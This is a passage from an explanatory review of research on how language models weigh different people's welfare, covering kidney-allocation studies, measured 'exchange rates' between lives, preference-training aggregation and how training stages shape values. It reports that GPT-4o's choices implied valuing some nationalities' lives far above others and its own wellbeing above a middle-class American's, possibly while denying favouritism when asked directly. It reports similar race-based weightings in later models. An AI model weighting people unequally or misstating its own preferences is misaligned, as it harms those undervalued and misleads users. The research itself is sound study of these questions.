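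In another set of cases, on which people disagree, the models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours they would work after the transplant, and less weight to obesity and time spent waiting. Anyone adding up welfare would count the years gained. But time spent waiting gives a patient a claim to the kidney even if it doesn't affect how much they would benefit, and none of the rules on the α scale recognises such a claim.

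The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. In the first experiment, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers against its own usual choice. When Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across all kinds of cases, while the models rarely did. Offering "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" instead made little difference.

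Fine-tuning on human decisions only partly changed this. After training on 3,960 choices, Qwen 3 14B correctly predicted 77% of new human choices between two patients, up from 58%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data did about as well. Fine-tuned models started flipping coins, but in more than 60% of those cases the human respondent had made a definite choice.

### Responsible but not penalised

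The patients in *Who Gets the Kidney?* differed in several ways. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) used two patients who differed only in their past habits. Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs, which can contribute to kidney failure, and Patient A had not. B had since stopped, and a doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long. The kidney could go to A, to B or to one of them chosen at random.

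Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to Patient A. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Across these, 82.6% of answers were to decide randomly. The models did hold patients responsible for their habits, as the average ratings show:

| Statement | Scale | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the behaviour | 1–5 | 4.42 | 4.43 |
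| B is responsible for the disease | 1–5 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| B is responsible for not getting the kidney | 1–5 | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| It would be unfair to decide by B's behaviour | 1–7 | 3.90 | 5.61 |
| Not getting the kidney would be B's own fault | 1–7 | 4.84 | 2.90 |

The first three ratings come from a version in which B had stopped in some cases and continued in others. The models blame the patient for the behaviour, but this doesn't affect who gets treated. Hosseini and colleagues call this pattern a "judgment–consequence gap".

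This result is good evidence about whether the models weigh people equally, but it provides no evidence about α. Since both patients would benefit equally, giving the kidney to A or to B produces the same two welfare levels in a different order. Every rule that counts people equally, from the utilitarian sum to maximin, is therefore indifferent between them. Insisting on A means giving A's welfare extra weight because B is to blame, which most of the models don't do.

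The formula does not explain why the models prefer a lottery. A planner who cares only about final welfare levels has no reason to prefer a lottery to simply picking A, because one patient lives and one dies either way. The models chose the lottery nearly every time, which suggests that they also value giving people equal chances, though they may have been avoiding the choice. When Hosseini and colleagues relabelled the third option for five of the models, "decide randomly" drew 79.3% of answers, "flip a coin" drew 73.5%, and even "decline to choose" drew 59.1%.

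The size of the gap depends on the set-up. The share of random decisions was 83% in the main experiment, where each model answered questions about many versions of the case in one conversation, and 64% when every question came in a fresh conversation. Two models were clear exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A and never randomised, and GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of its answers, compared with 3.2% for people.

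Hosseini and colleagues argue that reasoning widens the gap. The seven models that could run both ways randomised 88.0% of the time with reasoning on and 81.5% with it off. But two models account for most of the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A in 32.8% of answers without reasoning and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A at most 5% of the time in either mode, which left little room for change.

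Whether Patient B could have known about the health risk also affected models more than people. When B had no access to information about the risk, the models chose Patient A 7.5% of the time, down from 24.2%, while people's ratings of blame and fairness hardly changed.

Models may treat drinking as a sign of how well a transplant will work and not as a reason for punishment. That would explain why they preferred lighter drinkers in one kidney study, where heavy drinking could mean worse prospects, but mostly refused to penalise drinkers in the other, where the doctor had ruled that out. One result also fits this explanation. It comes from a version about hip replacements, in which smoking did not cause the illness but made complications after surgery more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of answers, although it had randomised every time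 for kidneys and for lung cancer treatment. But most models didn't change like this, and the two kidney studies used mostly different models. Asking one model about the same drinker with and without the doctor's assurance would test the explanation directly.

### Exchange rates between lives

The kidney cases compare one person with another. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how a model weighs different numbers of people from different groups. They turned many small choices into a single scale of value.

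They showed a model two short descriptions of the world and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always said "A" counted as indifferent. They then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

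P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time.

For lives, the outcomes are numbers of people from a group. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's utilities,

U(N) = a × ln N + b,

where N is the number of people, a measures how much numbers matter to the model, and b measures how much it favours the group. An exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two groups have equal utility. If a is the same for both groups, the rate is

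e^((b₁ − b₂) / a).

The researchers found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. The same method indicated that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny favouring any country's people if asked directly.

Under this formula, a mild preference can produce a large exchange rate. With the variances above and equal numbers of people in both groups, a difference in b of 0.35 makes a model choose the favoured group 64% of the time. The exchange rate is then 2 for a model with an a of 0.5, and 33 for a model with an a of 0.1. Both models favour the group equally strongly, but the second responds less to numbers, so it takes far more people on the other side to change its answer. An exchange rate of 33 doesn't necessarily mean that a model firmly believes one life is worth 33 others. And if a differs between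 the two groups, the rate changes with the number of people, so no single figure describes it.

The logarithmic curve conflicts with counting each life equally, even within one country. On this curve, going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10, but a planner who added up lives would value it ten times as much. The curve may partly reflect how well the model distinguishes large numbers rather than how much it values people.

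### What unequal rates do to equal weight

All the aggregation rules compared so far count each person equally. An exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life does not. Suppose a planner can save either 3 people in Japan or 20 in the United States. A planner who adds up lives saves the 20. One who gives each Japanese life a weight of 10 compares 30 with 20 and saves the 3.

The second planner still adds up people's welfare, but the unequal weights can look like a difference in α, as they can with a model that favours its user. Changing only the names or nationalities in a case, and checking whether the answer stays the same, would help detect unequal weights.

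GPT-4o's rate is hard to defend as concern for the worst off. A planner who weights everyone equally might reasonably favour a group whose members are worse off, but at α = 1 this would justify a weight of ten only if Americans were ten times as well off as Japanese people.

### Newer models and a dispute over the method

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an October 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to newer models and other groups, using outcomes about saving people from terminal illness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers implied that one Black life was worth about 8 white lives, and one South Asian life about 18. GPT-5's answers implied about equal value for all groups except white people, whose lives were worth about a twentieth as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave results similar to GPT-5's. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to equal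 weights for both race and sex.

Arctotherium sorts the models into four groups: the Claude models; GPT-5 with Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi K2; the two smaller GPT-5 models; and Grok. The company that made a model therefore doesn't reliably predict these rates, since GPT-5 was closer to DeepSeek's models than to its own smaller versions. The models also disagreed about which groups to value more. GPT-5 valued most immigrants two to three times as much as native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans more than four times as much as skilled immigrants.

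One result is strong evidence against reading these rates as values placed on people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from last, though the two terms largely describe the same people. The model must be responding to the words, perhaps to the kind of text in which each usually appears. The same could be true of words for race and nationality, and ruling that out would require describing each group in several ways.

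Critics of the original study, including the blogger Nostalgebraist, object that its question is ambiguous. "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" could mean "Which would you bring about?" or "Which would you rather hear as news?" The answers can differ, because news that someone has saved ten people from an illness also implies that at least ten people had it, which a reader might not welcome. When Nostalgebraist tried other framings, the estimated rates changed a great deal.

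In the method's defense, the fitted utilities predict choices the researchers held back, which would not be possible if the answers were random. This shows that the answers follow a pattern under one wording, as critics largely accept, but not that the pattern would survive another. Ajayi and colleagues later ran a test using outcomes from the same study and also found that preferences were less coherent than a good overall fit suggests.

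One of the original study's co-authors has said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. If so, the published rates describe quick, single-letter judgements. Some commenters conclude that the rates hardly matter, since a model making decisions about people's lives would probably reason first. Others reply that urgent decisions, in medicine for example, may be left to models that answer immediately. Comparisons of models' rules should report rates with and without reasoning, because two models could match in one condition and differ in the other.

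### Do more capable models value the same things?

The other main result of *Utility Engineering* is that models' utilities become more alike as models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 500 outcomes for 23 models and compared every pair of models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models value the outcomes in the same proportions. They ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. As scores rose, similarity increased and utilities varied less among models with similar scores. The researchers suspect overlapping training data is the reason.

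Some of this increase would appear even if all the models had the same values. Weaker models answered less consistently, which lowers their measured similarity to other models whatever their values. Dividing each similarity by the models' self-agreement would show how much of the increase remains.

The choice of outcomes also matters. The 500 include an asteroid devastating the Earth, a fall in global poverty and the gift of a kayak. Models can agree that the asteroid is bad and less poverty is good without agreeing on how to divide benefits between people or whose welfare counts for more. Arctotherium's results suggest that they don't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were both among the most capable models of late 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave noticeably different values to all the racial groups, while GPT-5 valued only one group differently from the rest.

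### Stated principles and concrete choices

Researchers can also ask models directly which principles they accept. The Greatest Good Benchmark (2025), which used models that are now out of date, measured agreement with two parts of utilitarian thinking. Most models endorsed impartial beneficence, the idea that everyone's welfare deserves equal concern, and most rejected instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help others. Neither answer determines a value of α, because someone who follows maximin can be as impartial as someone who adds up welfare, and none of the cases about kidneys or budgets requires harming one patient as a means of saving another.

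A more demanding approach is to have people agree on a principle before they know how it will affect them. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups choose a rule for distributing income without knowing which income each member would get. Most groups chose to maximise the average income while guaranteeing a minimum, and hardly any chose maximin, which makes the lowest income as high as possible. Researchers have since adapted the design to groups of AI agents and tested individual open-weight models behind a similar veil of ignorance.

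Two models that both chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum would still need to agree on the minimum to share a rule. Suppose one society gives three people incomes of 3, 9 and 9, and another gives them 5, 7 and 7. The first has the higher average, so a model that sets the minimum at 2 chooses it. A model that sets the minimum at 4 chooses the second, because the first leaves one person below 4. As with any choice behind the veil, a cautious model might endorse a minimum to protect itself.

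Models' choices match their stated principles in some cases but not in others. In the kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, the models call it unfair to decide by past behaviour, and most of them then decide by lottery, as that principle would suggest. The match fails for lives in different countries, where valuing one life as much as ten elsewhere conflicts with impartial beneficence and with the equal concern that GPT-4o may profess when asked directly.

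One possible explanation is that models apply equal treatment when they recognize that it is relevant. This is easy to recognize when two patients are identical except for one habit. In a quick comparison of two sentences about different numbers of people, the model may respond to the wording without first applying the principle. The co-author's remark that reasoning brings exchange rates closer to 1 fits this explanation. Researchers could test it by having the same model compare the same lives, first with a one-letter answer, then with time to reason, and finally after being asked whether nationality should matter.

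## Tracing a rule to training data or alignment methods

If several models followed the same aggregation rule, researchers could not tell from that alone where the models got it. Suppose two assistants from different companies both choose (4, 4) over (1, 9), and both have an inequality aversion (α) near 1. The companies probably trained them on much of the same web text, hired similar annotators and used answers from some of the same older models as examples. Any of these could produce the match, and so could a test that favours even splits. Disagreement between models doesn't settle the rule's origin either, because two models may learn the same rule in pretraining and then lose it in different ways. To find a cause, researchers have to change one part of the training and see whether the rule changes too.

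### Six possible causes

- Overlapping pretraining text. Developers draw on many of the same web pages and books, which contain countless remarks about who deserves what. Mazeika and colleagues suspected this cause when they found that more capable models' utilities were more alike.
- Similar post-training data and methods. Companies fine-tune on similar example answers, sometimes from the same public datasets, and ask annotators similar questions.
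- Training on other models' outputs. If two developers use answers from the same older model as examples, both new models may copy its habits.
- Written behaviour guidelines. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec", and developers train models to follow such documents.
- Greater capability. Better models might reason their way to similar answers, or just make fewer mistakes.
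- Artefacts of the test. Models may share a liking for the first option, for round numbers or for the word "equal".

Each cause predicts a different pattern when researchers compare models whose training differs in a known way:

| Cause | Pretrained model against its post-trained version | One base, different post-training | Different bases, same post-training | Successive generations | Different languages |
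|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Rule is present before post-training | Same rule | Same rule only if the bases share text | Slow change | Rule varies with each language's texts |
| Post-training data and methods | Rule appears or shifts | Different rules | Same rule | Sudden change with a new recipe | Weaker where post-training data are scarce |
| Other models' outputs | Rule shifts towards the source model's | Depends on the source model | Same rule if the source is the same | Changes with the source model | Strongest in the languages of the outputs |
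| Written guidelines | Rule shifts towards the guidelines | Depends on the guidelines | Same rule if the guidelines are the same | Changes with a new edition | Same rule in every language |
| Capability | Shifts only if capability does | Same rule at equal capability | Same rule at equal capability | Steady movement one way | Clearest in the languages the model handles best |
| Test artefact | Appears once the model can follow the format | Vanishes when the test changes | Vanishes when the test changes | Depends on the edition of the test | Changes with the translation |

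The table separates pretraining from post-training fairly well. It doesn't separate example answers, other models' outputs and written guidelines, which all work through post-training and would produce nearly the same pattern. Researchers would have to vary those three one at a time to tell them apart. Pretraining text and other models' outputs also overlap, since web text now contains a lot of model-written material.

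Guidelines are the easiest of these causes to inspect, but general statements about fairness don't settle how to weigh welfare. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started from a list of 211 values from Anthropic's constitution and kept 66 that they could test in a single conversation. An instruction as general as these values, such as "treat people fairly", fits every rule on the α scale, because all those rules count people equally. A guideline would determine α only if it stated how much total welfare a model may give up to help the worst-off person. General guidelines could more easily affect the weights on different people. One training target in their study is for a model to be honest and considerate towards third parties, which would count against favouring the user.

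### How preference training pools its annotators

Preference training uses a rule to combine many annotators' opinions into a single score for each answer. This rule is easy to confuse with the one a trained model applies when a user asks it to decide for a group. Both turn several people's preferences into one ranking, but the first combines the preferences of annotators and the second combines those of the people in the prompt.

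Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the first rule is. Standard preference training assumes that if two answers a and b have scores s(a) and s(b), an annotator prefers a with probability

e^s(a) / (e^s(a) + e^s(b)).

The developer then finds the scores that best fit the observed comparisons. But annotators' choices also depend on things the scores can't take into account, such as who the annotators are and what they need. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this "hidden context" and prove that, when it is present, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another answer.

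Fitting chooses scores that make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its observed one, if we ignore a small penalty on large scores that doesn't affect the order. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often they win. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, and a scoring model that can give any answer any score.

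Du's five options show how this differs from the rules on the α scale. Suppose they are five possible answers to a user, and that half of the annotators value them as Du's first person does and half as the second does. An answer gets a point for each other answer that a group likes less, and half a point for a tie. Dividing its total by 8, the largest total possible, gives its Borda count:

| Ratings by the two groups | Points from first group | Points from second group | Borda count |
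|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 75% |
| (1, 9) | 1 | 4 | 62.5% |
| (4, 2) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 2.5 | 31% |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0.5 | 31% |

The training score favours (4, 4), as the Nash product and maximin would. If the second group's rating of (1, 9) rises from 9 to 900, the Borda counts stay the same because that answer was already the group's favourite, but the sum and the Nash product would now both choose it. If the three weaker answers are removed, the remaining two tie at 50% each. No value of α reproduces this pattern, because the α formula depends on the size of each gain and ignores options that nobody chooses.

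Training that ignores the size of gains can hurt minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of welfare from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Including the information would raise average welfare by 3.2 points, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because users prefer that in 80% of the comparisons.

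Pooling still produces scores that rank answers by average utility if the hidden differences act like random noise that is the same for every answer. Otherwise, switching to another algorithm can't guarantee a better result, because comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to recover average utilities, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove.

### Why the pooling rule need not become the model's rule

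Suppose the annotators compare two recommendations for a group of strangers, one of (1, 9) and one of (4, 4). If every annotator thinks like a utilitarian, they will always choose (1, 9), and training will push the model towards maximizing the sum. If every annotator cares most about the worst-off person, they will always choose (4, 4), and training will push the model towards maximin. The developer uses a Borda count in both cases, so the difference in what the model learns about strangers comes from what the annotators think is right.

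The pooling rule matters more when annotators disagree. If 60% of them prefer the recommendation of (4, 4), it gets the higher score, and a model trained hard enough to score highly will recommend (4, 4) nearly always, not 60% of the time. The model then looks more firmly egalitarian than its annotators. Two companies whose annotators split 55 to 45 in opposite directions could produce models that disagree on almost every such case.

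The two rules are most alike when the annotators are themselves the people affected, as in the Pell Grant example. The chatbot's silence about the grant then favours one group's interests over another's. But even this chatbot might give a scholarship to the poorer of two students if a prompt described both and stated what each would gain. Experiments would be needed to show whether its tendency to omit the grant carries over to explicit choices like this.

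### Which stage sets a model's values

The experiments that compare training stages measured opinions on public questions or priorities among named values such as honesty and tradition. None measured an aggregation rule. Their results show how training can affect a model's values in general, but applying them to α requires a further assumption.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, through post-training. They repeatedly asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' responses the most. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration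 rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

The datasets lean the same way. Of the examples that Bhatia and colleagues sampled, 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach opinions. The same base model ended up with two different sets of opinions, as the table predicts if post-training data are the cause. Bhatia and colleagues trace WildChat's neutral answers to GPT-3.5, which suggests that one model's habits can reach another through training data.

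Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models further on two popular sets of human or machine preferences. They concluded that this stage rarely changes a model's values, though their figures leave some room for doubt. Supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 points with one training algorithm and 27 with another, which is more than training on Alpaca had moved them on immigration. In most pairs in these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took a similar stance but differed in style. The researchers also built pairs with opposite stances and rewarded the supportive one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs, then raised supportive answers on immigration by 53 points, while an algorithm that penalises departures from the starting model left them unchanged.

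If welfare rules behave like opinions, preference training will shift α only when the two answers in a pair recommend different trade-offs between people. Counting such pairs in the public datasets would be an easy first step.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that example answers had more effect than preference pairs. They tested models on the ten basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as power, tradition and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). When they retrained two small models with each method, fine-tuning on example answers moved the score further than DPO on preference pairs in 19 of 20 combinations of model and value. But the size of each shift depends on the data used, so this is not a general ranking of the methods.

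The developers of Olmo 3 7B have released its training data and a copy of the model from every stage of training. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) gave each copy 43,960 requests that each forced an implicit choice between two of 265 values. The ranking of values changed substantially during fine-tuning on examples and again during direct preference optimization (DPO), but changed little during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Values related to safety rose during fine-tuning and fell during DPO, even though the developers had curated the data for both stages.

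Sun and colleagues also tried to predict such changes without training, by comparing the model's internal activity on preferred and rejected answers. In the short version of the work, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, the predicted and actual changes from DPO had a rank correlation of 0.741. This links the changes to the dataset's contents much more closely than comparing finished models could. The same method could estimate whether a dataset would push a model towards equality or towards total welfare.

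However, the test measured in large part how readily a model refuses requests. For many values, refusing counted as the most supportive answer. Claude models' value rankings correlated positively with refusal, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 correlated negatively. Sun and colleagues built a second test without refusals, but safety-related values still tended to correlate with one another. Welfare tests have a similar problem. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol made no recommendation in some cases in Du's audit.

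### How training amplifies, preserves and passes on a leaning

The share of training data from each side also matters. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained three pretrained models in five ways, all of which began with fine-tuning on examples. One stopped there, and the other four added DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO rewards a model's better answers relative to its other attempts.

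On questions about content covered in training, every path exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples favoured one group, the trained model sided with that group more than 70% of the time. Paths that ended in GRPO exaggerated it least. Letting the models reason before answering kept their answers much closer to the proportions in the data. On questions the training hadn't covered, models still moved towards the majority group, but less, and the effect levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

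Amplification of this kind would make α hard to trace. A slight majority for equality in several companies' data could produce models that all look strongly egalitarian, and researchers could not tell from the finished models how slight the majority had been.

Removing a political leaning is harder than creating one. Liu, Xu and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B models that agreed with Democrats between 0% and 99% of the time. A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples brought all of them back to about 50%. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and in some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of data could restore balance. Two models given identical data in their final training stage can therefore still differ because of an earlier stage.

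Even models that end up with the same opinions can differ in how firmly they hold them. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried five ways of pushing a model towards the other side, and counted how many of the answers that matched its side switched. The table shows the results for models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training:

| Leaning after the first stage | Prompt cites a source for the other side | Prompt orders the other answer | Altered internal activity | Weakened last training stage | More training on the other side |
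|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 30% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 8% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 5% | 59% | 37% |

Models that had once leaned Republican were the hardest to shift with a prompt, but many of their answers switched back when the researchers weakened the last stage of training. A pressure test can therefore reveal parts of a model's history that its ordinary answers don't. If two open-weight models had the same α, weakening the last stage of each could show whether they acquired it at the same point in training.

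The experiment on passing values from one model to another bears most directly on agreement between different companies' models. Liu, Xu and colleagues had Llama "teacher" models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, on commonsense language, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for an opinion. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo "student" models on the answers. The student of a teacher that leaned towards one group sided with that group more than the other teacher's student did. This held for every combination of teacher's training path, test, pair of groups and student model.

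So a developer who uses another company's model only to generate maths solutions for training might also transfer some of that model's values to their own. In the experiment, the values that transferred were opinions that researchers had deliberately trained into the teacher models, and some of these opinions were very one-sided. A commercial model's inequality aversion may be weaker and may transfer less easily.

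### What different base models have in common

If pretraining text caused a shared rule, models with different bases should resemble one another before any common post-training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues provide some evidence of resemblance. They made copies of two Olmo 3 and two Qwen 3 base models and trained each copy to follow one value from Anthropic's constitution, using either example answers or preference pairs. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

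They also recorded, for each value, how a model's internal activity differed between answers that upheld the value and answers that violated it, and then measured how similar these differences were for every pair of values. The resulting maps of 66 values had an average rank correlation of 0.84 across the four base models and two training set-ups. Changing the model family made little difference, as the maps for Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B correlated at 0.90 when training used preference pairs and 0.86 when it used example answers.

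Liu, Bhatia and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that models share a space of values. That space could plausibly come from human language, in which honesty is closer to transparency than to playfulness. But models that share it can still have different priorities. For example, two models can both place equality close to fairness and far from efficiency, yet give up different amounts of total welfare for equality. Part of the resemblance may also come from training, because all the models in the preference-pair setup first received the same fine-tuning on neutral examples.

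The experiment also found that training on one value often changed how a model treated others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted which others would change, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity in internal activity was a better predictor, at 0.45. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) also stresses that values are interrelated, so training on one can change behaviour on another. A developer could therefore change a model's inequality aversion without writing any guideline about distribution, for example by training it to be more empathetic.

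Finished models share some values but differ in which they rank highest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 invented situations, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. They conclude that advanced models share a narrow core of values at the edge of the human range. In their main table, stimulation (valuing novelty and excitement) ranked first for all six GPT models, the DeepSeek model, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but achievement ranked first for Claude Opus 4.6 and universalism for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

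In a comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions, tuning always shifted the average answers and made them less varied. The direction of the shift depended on the developer: Qwen's tuning moved answers towards the human average, while tuning of earlier Llama models moved them in a very different direction. This suggests that the finished models' values come from post-training rather than pretraining, although the two families also have different pretraining data.

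Zhang, Chen and colleagues also report that values become more concentrated from one generation to the next, as a capability explanation would predict. Their table doesn't show this for recent GPT models, where the spread of answers rose from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. In a check on separate data, changing only the prompt moved the score past the researchers' threshold in 17 of 20 combinations of model and value. Because the scores are so sensitive to prompts, a common core could partly result from giving the models the same questionnaire.

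Comparisons across languages are the least explored. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues cite work by Kearney and colleagues (2026), who found that Claude's expressed values vary significantly with the language of the prompt. This variation is hard to explain if a set of guidelines works equally well in every language. It could come from each language's pretraining text, but also from uneven post-training or differences in how users phrase things.

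### Inside a model that gives money away

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internal workings on a distributive task, though it didn't compare stages of training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct played a dictator game with 100 units of money. It gave away 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt described the player as generous, and 22.1% when the prompt described the player as selfish.

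The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and the selfish prompts, about 0.024% of the total. To test whether these features affect giving, they kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' activity with its values from the selfish prompt. Most of the effect on giving came from 328 features that are otherwise most active in tasks requiring step-by-step reasoning. Replacing these alone lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a similar number of features associated with quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing randomly chosen features from the rest of the 2,048 lowered it by 0.6 points.

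They also combined the features into one direction and pushed the model along it while it answered a neutral prompt. Its offers moved towards an even split or towards nothing, depending on which way they pushed. The same push worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor sends money that the other player may partly return, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. This rose to 43.2% with a generous push and fell to 2.8% with a selfish one. The push barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't just make all numbers larger.

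The direction's name may not accurately describe what it represents. In the ultimatum game, the generous push also raised the smallest offer that the model would accept. A purely generous player would accept less, because refusing an offer leaves the other player with nothing. A concern for equal shares fits this result better, and it also fits the push moving dictator offers towards half rather than towards everything. Some of the features promote words such as "split" and "equal", so the direction could also represent the familiar idea that people in such games share evenly.

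Zhang, Wang and colleagues already used a version of the game that could separate these readings, in which the other player receives either a quarter of whatever the model gives or four times as much. If money stands in for welfare, the possible rules make very different predictions:

| Rule | Gives when the gift shrinks to a quarter | Gives when the gift is multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 100 |
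| Equal payoffs | 80 | 20 |
| Always half | 50 | 50 |

They used this version to check whether the push carries over from the ordinary game. Comparing the push's effect on the two amounts would also help show whether it strengthens a concern for equality, a concern for the total or a fixed habit.

The results show that altering these features changes how much this model gives. But the researchers found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so the results don't show that the features explain why it usually gives 46.4%. They also don't show where the features came from. A natural next step would be to look for them in the pretrained version of the same Llama model.

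### An experiment that could separate the causes

Two results from earlier tests come closer to the missing comparison, though neither concerns a planner's α. Phi 4 Reasoning is Phi 4 with further fine-tuning. In Cook and colleagues' dictator games, it offered about 20 percentage points less than Phi 4 under two of the three descriptions of the game. Further training can therefore change how a model divides money, but only in some settings. Waterschoot and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on the same human judgements, which brought the two models' average fairness ratings close together.

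A proper test would cross several base models with several kinds of post-training and measure α in every combination. The researcher would need at least these versions of each base:

1. A control version, fine-tuned only on examples that have nothing to do with values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues made such a set by removing value-related examples from a public dataset, which left 19,748.
2. Two versions fine-tuned on recommendations for groups, one set always favouring the largest total and the other always favouring the worst-off person.
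3. Two versions fine-tuned on ordinary maths answers, written by models that had themselves learned one of those two rules.
4. Two versions trained on written guidelines, one asking for fairness in general terms and the other stating an exact trade-off.

The control is necessary because a pretrained model often doesn't answer questions in the required format. Without the control, a rule that seems to appear during post-training might only reflect the model's new ability to reply with "A" or "B".

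All versions would then judge the same planner cases, with welfare stated directly, labels swapped and several wordings. A convenient measure is the equal outcome that a model treats as exactly as good as (1, 9), which is 5 points of welfare each for the utilitarian sum and 3 for the Nash product. For two bases and the two versions from the second step, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

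| | Trained towards the total | Trained towards the worst off |
|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Base 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Switching the training examples changes the result by 2.2 points here, while switching the base model changes it by 0.2. If the base model mattered more, the rows would differ more than the columns. If the examples had a large effect on one base model and none on the other, neither cause could explain the results alone. Each combination needs several training runs because results can differ between runs even with the same data.

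A result like this would show that example answers can set the rule, but not that they do so in the models people use. It would help to measure α after each training stage of a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3, to see where it changes. It would also help to fine-tune a model on one kind of case, such as restaurant choices, and test it on others, such as patients or household goods. If the model changes only on restaurant choices, it has learned how to answer those questions rather than a general rule. Phi-4 failed in a similar way when it was fine-tuned on people's fairness judgements, mostly learning to give the most common human answer.

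Pretraining is the most expensive cause to test. Comparing Llama with Qwen isn't enough, because their base models were trained on overlapping web text, and a rule learned from that text would appear in both. A researcher could train small models from scratch, with and without passages that discuss how to divide things, or continue pretraining an existing model on texts written in support of one rule. To test whether capability affects the rule, the researcher would train models of several sizes on identical data and compare their fitted equal outcomes.

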